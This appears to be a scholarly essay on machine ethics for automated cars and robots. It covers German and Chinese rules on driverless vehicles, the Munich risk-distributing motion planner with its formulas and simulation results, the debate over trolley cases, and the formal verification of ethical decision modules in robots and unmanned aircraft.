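The three conditions differ in how easily the KBA could verify them. It could check that a planner does not weigh people by age or gender by inspecting the planner's inputs, or by running the same simulated accident with different victims and comparing the results. To check that the car reduces harm, the KBA would first need a measure of harm, which the Act does not supply. The ban on weighting also does not clearly cover a car that detects some people less reliably than others. Hölzer points out that sensors have more trouble with small objects, including children, and that training data may underrepresent some groups. A car could therefore hit more children even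 if its planner treats everyone equally, and a test of the planner alone would not detect the problem.

The car's keeper must save data after every accident, near miss and unplanned swerve, including the car's position, speed and acceleration, the weather, the software version and any commands sent to the car from outside. After an accident, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can demand this data, and injured people can request it for legal claims. The law does not expressly require the keeper to store which people the car detected or which manoeuvres it rejected. An investigator would need that information to tell whether the car had weighed one person against another.

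There has been little chance to see these checks applied. According to *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, Germany has stalled between trials and regular operation while other countries have moved ahead.

### Experts, parliament and the public

The Commission's claim to authority rests on expertise. Raz's argument for following experts supports its advice on preventing accidents, but not its position on offsetting, because the members disagreed and so gave no single judgement to follow. A minister chose the members, two of them worked for carmakers, and rule 12 gives the public a right to information but not to a say. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, is quoted by Paulo and colleagues as seeing nothing wrong with trusting specialists, but finding it unfortunate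 that citizens had no opportunity to voice their preferences, especially when the specialists disagreed.

The statute partly fixes this, because pedestrians can vote for members of parliament and a later parliament can change the law. But the process was hurried. The car industry's association complained that there was very little time to comment on the draft (VDA, 2021), and the Bundestag held the second and third readings on the same day.

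Parliament's authority also covers only the questions it decided. It may have had good reason not to say whether the number of victims should count, since the Constitutional Court might have struck down an order to save the larger group. But someone still has to write the code, so the commission and the statute have together left this decision, within the limits of the Act, to the manufacturer, which has the weakest right to make it.

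China has so far issued guidance through an expert body. In July 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines through a subcommittee of the national ethics committee (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics*, 2025). The guidelines put human life first, both inside and outside the vehicle. In unavoidable accidents, cars should highly respect life and actively seek to minimise harm (Li, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, 2025). Those two instructions conflict in the same case that divided the German experts. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told Wang and Liu (*Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, 2025) that developers must fully consider the public's values, but this leaves open how to find out what those values are and how much they should count.

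Paulo and colleagues argue that the public's moral preferences should count for something. Lawmakers in a democracy routinely respond to what people want, and it would be odd to make an exception for moral preferences. Professional philosophers are not clearly better judges, since studies have found that the order and wording of questions sway their intuitions too. Paulo and colleagues accept, however, that new laws must respect constitutional rights and that lawmakers must be able to dismiss a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons.

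In a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair turn this into a procedure. They start from the collective reflective equilibrium of Savulescu and his colleagues and add human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, survey results conflict on whether cars should favour the young, and so do moral theories, since a Kantian would forbid it and a utilitarian might require it. The human right to equality breaks the tie in favour of ignoring age, which German law also requires.

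The procedure is less helpful in deciding whether to protect the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair consider the preference for doing so perhaps their most important finding. They cite Bigman and Gray's second study, reporting that 81.6% of participants chose to save more lives even when equal treatment was an option. Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the figures, and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. If Hölzer is right, the first study still supports the preference, since 60% chose to save more lives, but the preference is far from overwhelming.

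Both sides can appeal to human rights, so human rights do not settle the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the state's duty to protect life, which the European Court of Human Rights recognises, may require it to save some people rather than let everyone die. The strict reading of dignity forbids the state to save them by sacrificing someone else's life. A German majority could not override that objection by vote, because the Basic Law does not allow parliament to abolish the guarantee of dignity. After a proper public debate, parliament could still propose a rule on the number of lives at stake and let the Constitutional Court decide whether counting lives violates dignity.

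## A motion planner that distributes risk, built in Munich

German law leaves carmakers to decide how much risk a car may shift from one person to another. They must decide this even for cars that never crash. A car that follows a cyclist at five metres instead of fifteen has less room to stop if she falls, so she bears more risk while the passenger gains almost nothing. Poszler's *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024) treats following distance as a decision about how to distribute risk fairly in traffic. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from the IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), raises the same question about braking.

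In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to make such decisions explicit. They built a motion planner, the software that picks a car's path and speed for the next few seconds, that compares the risk each path imposes on each person. Probabilities allow finer distinctions than traditional ethical theories. Poszler told European Scientist's *Safer algorithm for self drive cars* that those theories had led to a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle.

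### Whether trolley cases matter

Some philosophers think that a focus on risk should replace trolley cases. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes, and the outcomes in a trolley case are always known. Johannes Himmelreich added in 2018 that a car is unlikely to face a trolley case if it is moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice, and probably lacks the control to choose if it is going too fast to stop. He preferred to study mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. In Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, Heather Roff objects that a car acts on many overlapping probability distributions rather than making one black-and-white decision.

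Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments of this kind. One is that trolley cases will never happen. Keeling thinks they might, but that they would be useful even if they didn't. No real gas fits the ideal gas law exactly, but the law still predicts how real gases behave. Trolley cases are also useful simplifications, because they isolate one morally relevant feature at a time. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and a driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into him. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill him. Most people would presumably say it may brake instead, so something else must matter too, such as the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

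Keeling answers the argument from risk by saying that a car weighing uncertain outcomes still needs a value for each outcome, as in Goodall's formula, and that trolley cases help to settle those values. But trolley cases help less in deciding how to distribute the risk of harm before anyone is hurt, which is the problem the Munich planner addresses.

Himmelreich also pointed out that trolley cases suggest explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks that have none. Keeling concedes that this rules out having a car run algorithms like Leben's during a crash, partly because the car cannot know everyone's chances of survival. An account of what makes an action right can still guide the engineers, even if the car never reasons with it. The gap between rules and networks may also be narrower than Himmelreich or Keeling assumed, since the Munich planner uses a neural network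 to predict traffic and an explicit formula to choose a path.

The remaining argument is that cars need a political compromise rather than a moral answer. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments and are still widely accepted. If a society agreed on an immoral rule for its cars, there would still be a moral reason to reject it.

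People in the industry have made the simpler claim that a good driverless car will not get into such situations. In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016), Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, reported nothing close to a trolley problem in millions of automated miles. David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, went further in August 2026. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, he calls the trolley problem a myth, arguing that a driverless car could in theory always prevent the accident.

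Waymo seems to expect deaths, since it has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone (Streetsblog USA, *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*, 2025). One of its cars struck a child in January 2026 (Defant, *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, 2026). That collision counts against the idea that driverless cars can prevent every accident in practice, though it is not evidence that the car chose between victims.

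The theory is doubtful too. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. To be sure of stopping for someone who steps out from behind a van five metres ahead, it must already be travelling below about 32 km/h. A company could program its cars to pass every parked van at that speed or slower, but it would then be trading its passengers' time against pedestrians' safety. So even if Twohig's claim were true, it would remove the dilemmas but leave the question of risk.

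### How the planner estimates risk

The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and scores those in the highest level that isn't empty. It follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, then starts again.

To estimate risk, the planner uses a neural network to predict the most likely path of each road user, with a normal distribution around it to represent the uncertainty. The planner combines this prediction with the shapes of the objects to calculate p, the probability of a collision at each moment.

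It also needs an estimate of harm, which, as in ethical valence theory, depends mainly on the change in a person's velocity. If A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. When a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, her velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A second formula converts the change into a harm between 0 and 1:

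H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues obtained the constants by fitting this curve to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse.

The model leaves out age, gender and damage to property, and the researchers deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But H approaches 1 when a serious injury is almost certain, whether or not the person is likely to die. At high speeds, the planner can therefore barely distinguish a path that would probably kill someone from one that would probably break her leg badly. Goodall wanted this distinction among a car's first rules.

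The risk to a person on a given path is the highest value that p · H reaches at any moment:

R = max (p · H)

The researchers use the maximum because the probabilities at successive moments are not independent, so adding them would count the same danger repeatedly. The drawback is that half a second of danger scores the same as three seconds at the same level.

The planner counts only collisions that involve the car itself. In Keeling's example it would leave the crowd out of its calculation and so have no reason to hit the motorcyclist, which is probably the right result. But if the car cut in front of another vehicle and caused it to crash into a third, the planner would ignore that crash too.

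### Four principles and a ceiling

Four principles determine the risk score of each path, where n is the number of road users:

- The Bayes principle favours a low average risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n
- The equality principle favours small differences in risk: J_E = the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of people
- The maximin principle favours a low worst possible harm: J_M = (the largest H)^γ
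- The responsibility principle discounts the risk to people who helped to create the danger: J_R = Σ r_i · R_i

The planner combines them as

J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

The weights w set the importance of each principle. In normal driving, the planner adds penalties for slow progress and discomfort, so it also has to trade safety against making progress.

Before scoring any paths, the planner discards those whose risk exceeds a ceiling, called the maximum acceptable risk, as long as at least one path stays within it. For example, a car behind a group of cyclists may not overtake if the risk exceeds the ceiling, because it can stay behind them. If every path exceeds the ceiling, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises J_Risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues compare the ceiling to a speed limit, which also implicitly sets how much danger a society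 accepts in exchange for mobility. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set it, but expect the public to demand much greater safety.

Under the responsibility principle, a person's responsibility depends on whether they have broken a traffic rule, how much danger their vehicle brings to the road, and what room they had to act differently. The car calculates where each road user could legally and physically go. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user counts as partly responsible, and r_i rises from 0 towards 1. Drivers of cars and trucks always get a small r_i because of their vehicles' mass. One aim is to discourage pedestrians from relying on driverless cars to stop and stepping in front of them.

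At r = 0.5, the Bayes principle should count only half of a jaywalker's risk. The researchers keep r below 1 so that nobody's risk disappears, and they give J_R the same weight as J_B so that the car never gains by endangering a responsible person for no benefit. The equal weights ensure this only if J_R is divided by the number of people, as J_B is, but the printed formula leaves out that division.

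The principle is also hard to apply fairly. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for her life. Because the planner ignores age, it would also have no basis for excusing a six-year-old who chases a ball into the road.

### Two people and three paths

Suppose a car can take one of three paths, each of which puts two people at risk. Path A imposes risks of 0.010 and 0.002 on them, path B imposes 0.007 on each, and path C imposes 0.010 on each. Path C looks like the worst choice.

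| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the first person | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Risk to the second person | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Total risk | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| J_B (average) | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| J_E (difference) | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| J_B + J_E | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

A car that minimises total risk takes path A, while a car that protects whoever faces the highest risk takes path B. A car that gives equal weight to average risk and equality also takes B. It takes A only if average risk has more than eight times the weight of equality.

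The same equal weights rank C ahead of A, even though C endangers the second person more and makes nobody safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. It happens whenever the equality principle has more than half the weight of the Bayes principle, because raising the lowest risk then reduces the weighted J_E by more than it increases the weighted J_B. A planner could avoid it by first discarding any path that is worse for someone and better for nobody than another path.

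The maximin principle complicates the choice between A and B because it compares paths by their worst possible harm, regardless of its probability. Suppose that on path A the first person faces a 2% chance of a harm of 0.5 and the second a 1% chance of a harm of 0.2, while on path B each person faces a 1% chance of a harm of 0.7. Maximin favours A because its worst harm is lower, although the highest risk is lower on B.

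The exponent γ determines how much this matters. At γ = 1, the maximin costs are 0.5 and 0.7, much larger than the other numbers in the table, so A has the lower total cost by a wide margin. At γ = 20, they shrink to about 0.000001 and 0.0008, and B has the lower total. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, and the choice of an exponent that looks purely technical can determine who bears the risk.

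Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose own planner is described below, report an objection that some of the four principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose one another. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) also commented on the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. The planner has weights because its principles can conflict, so conflict between them is not in itself a flaw. However, the average lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for one. This is hard to reconcile with the German commission's rule against offsetting victims, unless that rule covers only deaths and not chances of harm.

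### The European recommendations

The planner draws on *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by fourteen independent experts for the European Commission. About half of its twenty recommendations concern data, privacy and the fairness of algorithms, and three others concern how cars distribute risk.

Recommendation 1 is that driverless cars should not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving, overall or for any category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians. It applies to each new model and each software update, so a manufacturer cannot use a good average to conceal a dangerous update. Cleaner air or less congestion cannot compensate for more injuries. The recommendation is stricter than Germany's positive balance of risks, which applies only to total harm.

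Under Recommendation 5, cars should go further and reduce existing inequalities. If cyclists' share of deaths exceeds their share of time on the road, regulators may require cars to slow down near them or give them more space. Bonnefon and colleagues deny that this treats cyclists' lives as more valuable, since it corrects a disadvantage that human drivers partly cause. They require that the car be able to detect the group reliably and that the total harm to other groups not rise above its current level. They also suggest extra caution around young children, whose movements are hard to predict. The Munich planner's responsibility principle could work against this if the child breaks a traffic rule.

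Recommendation 6 treats a dilemma as an extreme case of risk management. The experts consider a car's behaviour acceptable by default if it followed the principles of risk distribution throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. They do not list the right outcome for every crash. The Munich planner fits this approach well because it scores risk the same way on an empty street and just before a collision. This default gives manufacturers confidence to sell their cars, but it relies on the everyday distribution of risk being fair.

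A planner cannot establish that it is in line with all twenty recommendations, though Geisslinger and colleagues believe theirs is the first that is. Its equality principle compares the risks to people around the car at one moment, whereas recommendation 5 compares categories of road users over many journeys, relative to their time on the road. A car could equalise risk in every encounter and still leave cyclists with far more injuries per hour than drivers, if cyclists have more encounters with cars.

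### What happened in simulation

The researchers ran the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing motion planners. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. They cover cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China.

The researchers weighted the ethical planner's principles equally and compared the planner with a selfish one that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignores risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each of three groups: the car, all other road users, and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Most of the remaining risks were close to zero under all three planners.

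Taking risk into account reduced it for everyone. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner significantly lowered the risk to others, especially vulnerable road users. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as shifting risk from vulnerable people to the car, with a benefit to those people that is larger than the disadvantage to the car. Vulnerable road users still faced the highest risk, because collisions hurt them more.

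These results are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers measured risk with the same formulas that the ethical planner tries to minimise. The simulated accidents are a better check, and in them vulnerable road users suffered similar total harm under the ethical and selfish planners, despite their lower calculated risk under the ethical one. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but if the risk model is inaccurate, the lower risk figures are also in doubt.

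The other road users in the simulations followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers could not test the responsibility principle. They also did not compare the planner with human drivers, which recommendation 1 would require.

### Whose view of the risk

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from what the car itself can detect and predict. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this is not enough, because the danger can be greater from another driver's perspective. For example, a car may calculate that it can safely overtake through a driver's blind spot and pull in sharply, but she cannot predict the manoeuvre, so she is surprised and could react badly.

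They say the Munich planner ignores such asymmetries. The criticism is fair for uncertainty, since the planner does not account for how well other people can predict the car, but not for severity, since the formula for Δv gives very different harms for a pedestrian and a passenger in the same collision.

Their own planner has three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the car's risk as the car estimates it, the altruistic setting minimises the risk to others from their perspectives, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two. The planner also tries to stay close to a planned route and speed. They simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 at a T-junction and the rest involving merging or a motorway. In one left turn at the T-junction, the egoistic car turned before another vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective cars waited for it to pass.

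Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting did worst overall, putting the car at significant risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did. An owner who set an ethical knob to full altruism might therefore endanger herself with little added safety for others.

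Even when it considered other people's perspectives, the car merged into a narrow gap if they could predict its movements well. If they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, because models of how people predict a driverless car are still at an early stage. A real car would have to estimate whether the driver ahead has noticed it, and a wrong estimate could make it assertive when the driver has not. As in the Munich study, the simulated vehicles did not react to the car.

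### Who sets the weights

The weights in the Munich planner are examples, and so far nobody has chosen them on the public's behalf. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users to set the weights and the ceiling, and they planned to survey people's preferences in user studies. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different values. They borrow the phrase "user choice" from the European experts, but the experts' recommendation 8 is about consent to data collection. A driver's choice of w_E affects a cyclist much more than the driver's choice of privacy settings does.

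User studies would also repeat a problem with the Moral Machine, because stating a preference is not the same as giving permission. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez explain why in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* by separating moral questions from political ones. A driver who decides how to balance speed against safety on her own journey faces a moral question about what she should do given other people's interests. When a society decides how car software must balance them, the question is political, because it concerns what the society's members should do together. According to the paper, a political decision is good if it promotes the ends the community has set for itself.

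This is a good reason not to let engineers or individual owners set the weights. It does less to protect a minority, since a community of motorists could rank speed first and leave cyclists to bear the consequences. As Keeling points out, collective agreement does not make a rule moral. Recommendation 1 addresses a similar concern by requiring that no category of road user end up worse off than with conventional cars.

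A legislature could more sensibly decide on results, such as the maximum acceptable risk or how much safer cyclists should become, and require manufacturers to find weights that achieve them. It would struggle to debate whether w_E should be 0.3 or 0.4. Bonnefon and colleagues call for the wider public to take part in such decisions through inclusive deliberation. Much of the vocabulary would first need to be defined, and an essay in Poszler's dissertation lists value-laden terms that still lack a technical specification.

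Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes a rival proposal from a Stanford researcher, who would apply the existing social contract around driving to automated vehicles. An advantage is that the public already lives by that contract. But human drivers have never had to state how they weigh a cyclist's risk against their own, so engineers would still have to translate the contract into numbers.

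### What simulation can verify

Because the researchers published their code, anyone can easily confirm that the planner picks the path with the lowest score, does not use age or gender as inputs, and stays within the ceiling whenever an acceptable path exists. With the right scenarios, testers could also measure how often it levels down.

It is much harder to show that the scores correspond to real danger. The planner models only uncertainty about how other road users will move, and leaves out errors in detecting them and in controlling the car. Its harm estimates depend on American crash data, which may not fit the vehicles and roads of other countries. Small errors can change the decision. In the example above, if the first person's harm on path A were 0.625 instead of 0.5, the total risk of A would rise from 0.012 to 0.0145, and B would have the lower total risk.

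A simulation that uses the same harm estimates as the planner cannot detect this kind of error. Testers could at least vary the estimates within their margins of error, rerun the 2,000 scenarios and report how often the car changes its path. If the path rarely changes, the uncertainty matters little to the choice. Frequent changes would show a regulator that the planner's judgements about fairness are less precise than they appear, because they depend partly on chance features of its crash data.

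As of February 2023, the university planned to move from simulation to road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM (2023)). Road tests can reveal errors in perception and prediction, but one vehicle will probably have far too few collisions to check the harm estimates. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend supplementing crash statistics with records of near-collisions and sudden braking. Those records could show within months whether cyclists have more close calls than the planner predicts, but not how badly a collision would have hurt them.

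## Robots whose ethical choices were formally verified

A planner that passes two thousand simulated scenarios may still fail in the next one. Model checking covers every state a model can reach, but the model has to be small. Researchers in Liverpool and Bristol therefore applied it to machines much simpler than a car, such as small robots near a hole and an unmanned aircraft with another aircraft heading straight for it. They separated the ethical choice from the software that moves the machine so that they could prove properties of the choice alone.

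### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is a simulator inside a robot. It predicts what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby for each action the robot could take, and an ethical rule then selects an action. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) gives the example of a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on or turn right. Going straight on would take it into the hole, and turning right would probably make it bump into the person. A robot programmed only to avoid accidents would therefore stand still or turn left, and the person would fall in.

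Under Winfield's rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person, even if that means a collision. Winfield notes that the rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. He does not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

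His team tested the rule with real robots and a virtual hole. A second robot, standing in for the person, could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. This robot turned away from anything in its path, so the first robot could save it by getting in the way, and did so in every run.

The team then added another stand-in, so that two "people" were in danger at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was clearly time to save one. Videos of the failures showed the robot starting towards one, then detecting the other and turning back.

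The scoring helps to explain this. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, illustrate the engine with scores of 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. On that scale, blocking either stand-in scores 4 + 10 = 14, while saving neither scores 20. The two rescues tie, so a slight movement by the robot or either stand-in can change which looks better. The robot may have chosen the best action at each turn and still ended up with the worst result.

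Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between two people, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. His view of who has the right to decide is respectable, but the robot still had to act, and in 14 runs it saved neither stand-in because it had no such rule. A reader of his post pointed out that in Asimov's novels a robot facing a tie picks at random and then sticks to its choice. Doing the same would probably have saved one stand-in in most of those runs.

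### Model checking the engine

Trials cannot show what a robot would do in runs that nobody has tried, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in Java for a model checker. The checker's search has to end, so they replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot can reach any square in one move, and at every step two people each have a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

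The rewritten engine puts people before robots. For each action, it adds up the scores for the people, and it keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From those, it keeps the ones that are best for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

The model checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not confirm that nobody ever falls into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. The researchers then proved the narrower claim that a person never falls in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

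For the same program, another model checker, which calculates probabilities, found that one of the two people never falls into the hole and the other falls in about 72% of the time. The robot's first move always takes it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to the other person. The proved property applies only when a safe path exists, so a robot can still satisfy it after its own move has removed that path. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine simulates one action at a time and cannot foresee that an action will leave it with only bad options.

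They also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision or the robot in a collision. That makes 65,536 cases. In all of them, if the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a person in the hole, every other action would have done the same. This result is stronger than the one for the grid because it does not depend on how people move or where the hole is.

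Neither proof covers the robots that wavered, because they ran a Python program that added up weighted scores for danger and distance. The Java version replaced this sum with strict priorities.

### Ranking an aircraft's emergency plans

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues programmed a software agent to decide when an unmanned aircraft should break the rules of the air in an emergency to avoid something worse. Such agents have "beliefs" and "plans", though the terms do not imply that the aircraft thinks. Beliefs are the information the agent has stored about the world, which may be wrong, and plans are instructions for reaching a goal in given circumstances.

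In normal flight, the agent follows plans that comply with the rules of the air, which the researchers assume to be ethical. If no plan applies, or the current one is not working, the agent requests new ones from a separate route planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it may violate. Each concern has a rank that depends on the phase of flight, and a higher rank means a worse violation.

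Let n_k(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p may violate. To compare plans p and q, the agent finds the highest rank k at which n_k(p) and n_k(q) differ, and prefers the plan with the smaller number at that rank. If the numbers match at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

In one example, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three plans:

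| Plan | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | 500-foot rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field with people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty public road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The field with people is worse than both other plans at rank 5. The remaining two are equal at rank 4, and the road is better at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

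The ordering ignores how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do. One walker at the far end of a field counts the same as a crowd in the middle, and no amount of damage to infrastructure can outweigh either. Germany's rule that human life has the highest priority has the same problem. In practice, somebody has to decide how small a risk must be before the planner can ignore it when labelling a plan. That decision is as much an ethical choice as the ranking, but it is built into a component that the researchers did not verify.

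They verified the agent in another emergency, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The rules tell the unmanned aircraft to turn right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2).
- Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (4).
- Landing at once risks hitting an aircraft (4) and objects on the ground (3), and breaks the 500-foot rule (2).

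The agent turns left, and if that fails it returns to base.

The model checker tried every order of events, letting each plan succeed or fail and the intruder appear or vanish at any point. For each of the four concerns, it confirmed that if the agent chose a plan that might violate that concern, every plan it had not yet tried also violated something at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

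These four properties do not determine which plan the agent chooses when plans are tied. Once the left turn has failed, an agent that chose to land immediately would satisfy them too, because both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues add that similar properties can be used to show that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

The same four researchers returned to the approach in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). According to Charisi and colleagues, the paper's ranking is a version of the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of duties, and the agent still relies on outside components to identify which principles an action would break.

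### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

The aircraft existed only in software, but Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put a verified decision module on a physical robot, a small humanoid called NAO, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. The module sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that moves the robot. It simulates each proposed task, and if all of them would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the person.

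The module then applies Asimov's laws in order. It ranks tasks first by how far they keep the person from danger, then by how well they obey an order, and then by how far they keep the robot from danger. If two tasks keep the person beyond a set distance from danger, the module treats them as equal and moves on to the next law. These distances also reflect values, since a larger one for the robot's own safety makes the robot more self-protective.

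In the experiments, another NAO stood in for the person. The robot obeyed when the stand-in ordered it to walk to a dangerous object. If the stand-in was also walking towards the object, the robot intercepted the stand-in before obeying. Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration of each experiment, which they describe as representative, so the results provide little evidence of how often the robot would fail.

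The proof was much harder to obtain than the one for the aircraft. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and each of the three laws took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after assuming that if task A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Even then, the model had about 1.7 million states, and each law took roughly three days to check.

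Without that assumption, the model checker had quickly found a case in which the robot does nothing because each of the three tasks loses to another, as in Condorcet's paradox. The assumption is reasonable for distances. But in the rescue experiments the robot chose among five tasks, not three. The result probably extends to five because the laws compare tasks in pairs, but the model checker did not establish this.

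### Duties, permissions and time

Ranking the available actions is only one way to formalise ethics. Deontic logic is a logic of duties. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(a) means that a is obligatory. An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden:

F(a) = O(not a)
P(a) = not F(a)

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that Winfield started with consequences because a simulation can estimate them. He found it much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty. Bremner and colleagues describe one attempt, by Selmer Bringsjord's group, in which a robot guarding a prisoner of war must decide whether to hit back when attacked. The software has to detect that the robot's goal of self-defence conflicts with its duties to the prisoner.

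Deontic logic can also represent duties that arise only when someone breaks another duty. A driver must not hit anyone, but if she does, she must stop and help. The aircraft's ranking has no such duties, because all its concerns apply at once. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) formalise several rival principles for checking a plan, including utilitarianism, three versions of "do no harm" and the doctrine of double effect. To apply double effect, a program has to represent whether a harm is a means to the robot's goal or only a side effect. Neither the hole scores nor the aircraft's ranks record this distinction.

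Many duties also concern the order of events. Temporal logic has operators for "always" and "eventually", so it can express a requirement that permission come before a dangerous action. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives the example of a rule that help must follow within two steps of detecting a threat to life. A similar rule requiring Winfield's robot to block one of the stand-ins within a set time whenever it can would have ruled out the wavering. A model checker could have found the problem before the trials by producing a sequence of turns that saves nobody.

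Drechsler and Plump describe two recent combinations of these logics. In 2025, Priya and Rao used a deontic temporal logic to verify fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2026, Ghosh and Smith used model checking on an unmanned aircraft whose actions they classed as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

They propose using formal properties throughout an AI system's development, both in training and in choosing actions. In their demonstration program, each property has a priority, and the program compares actions much as the aircraft agent does. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program prefers a lie to the truth because protecting life (priority 100) outranks truthfulness (50). If two actions violate the same properties, it reports that its rules give no basis for choosing between them. This is more transparent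 than a hidden tie-breaker, but it is little help when a robot has no time to ask a person what to do.

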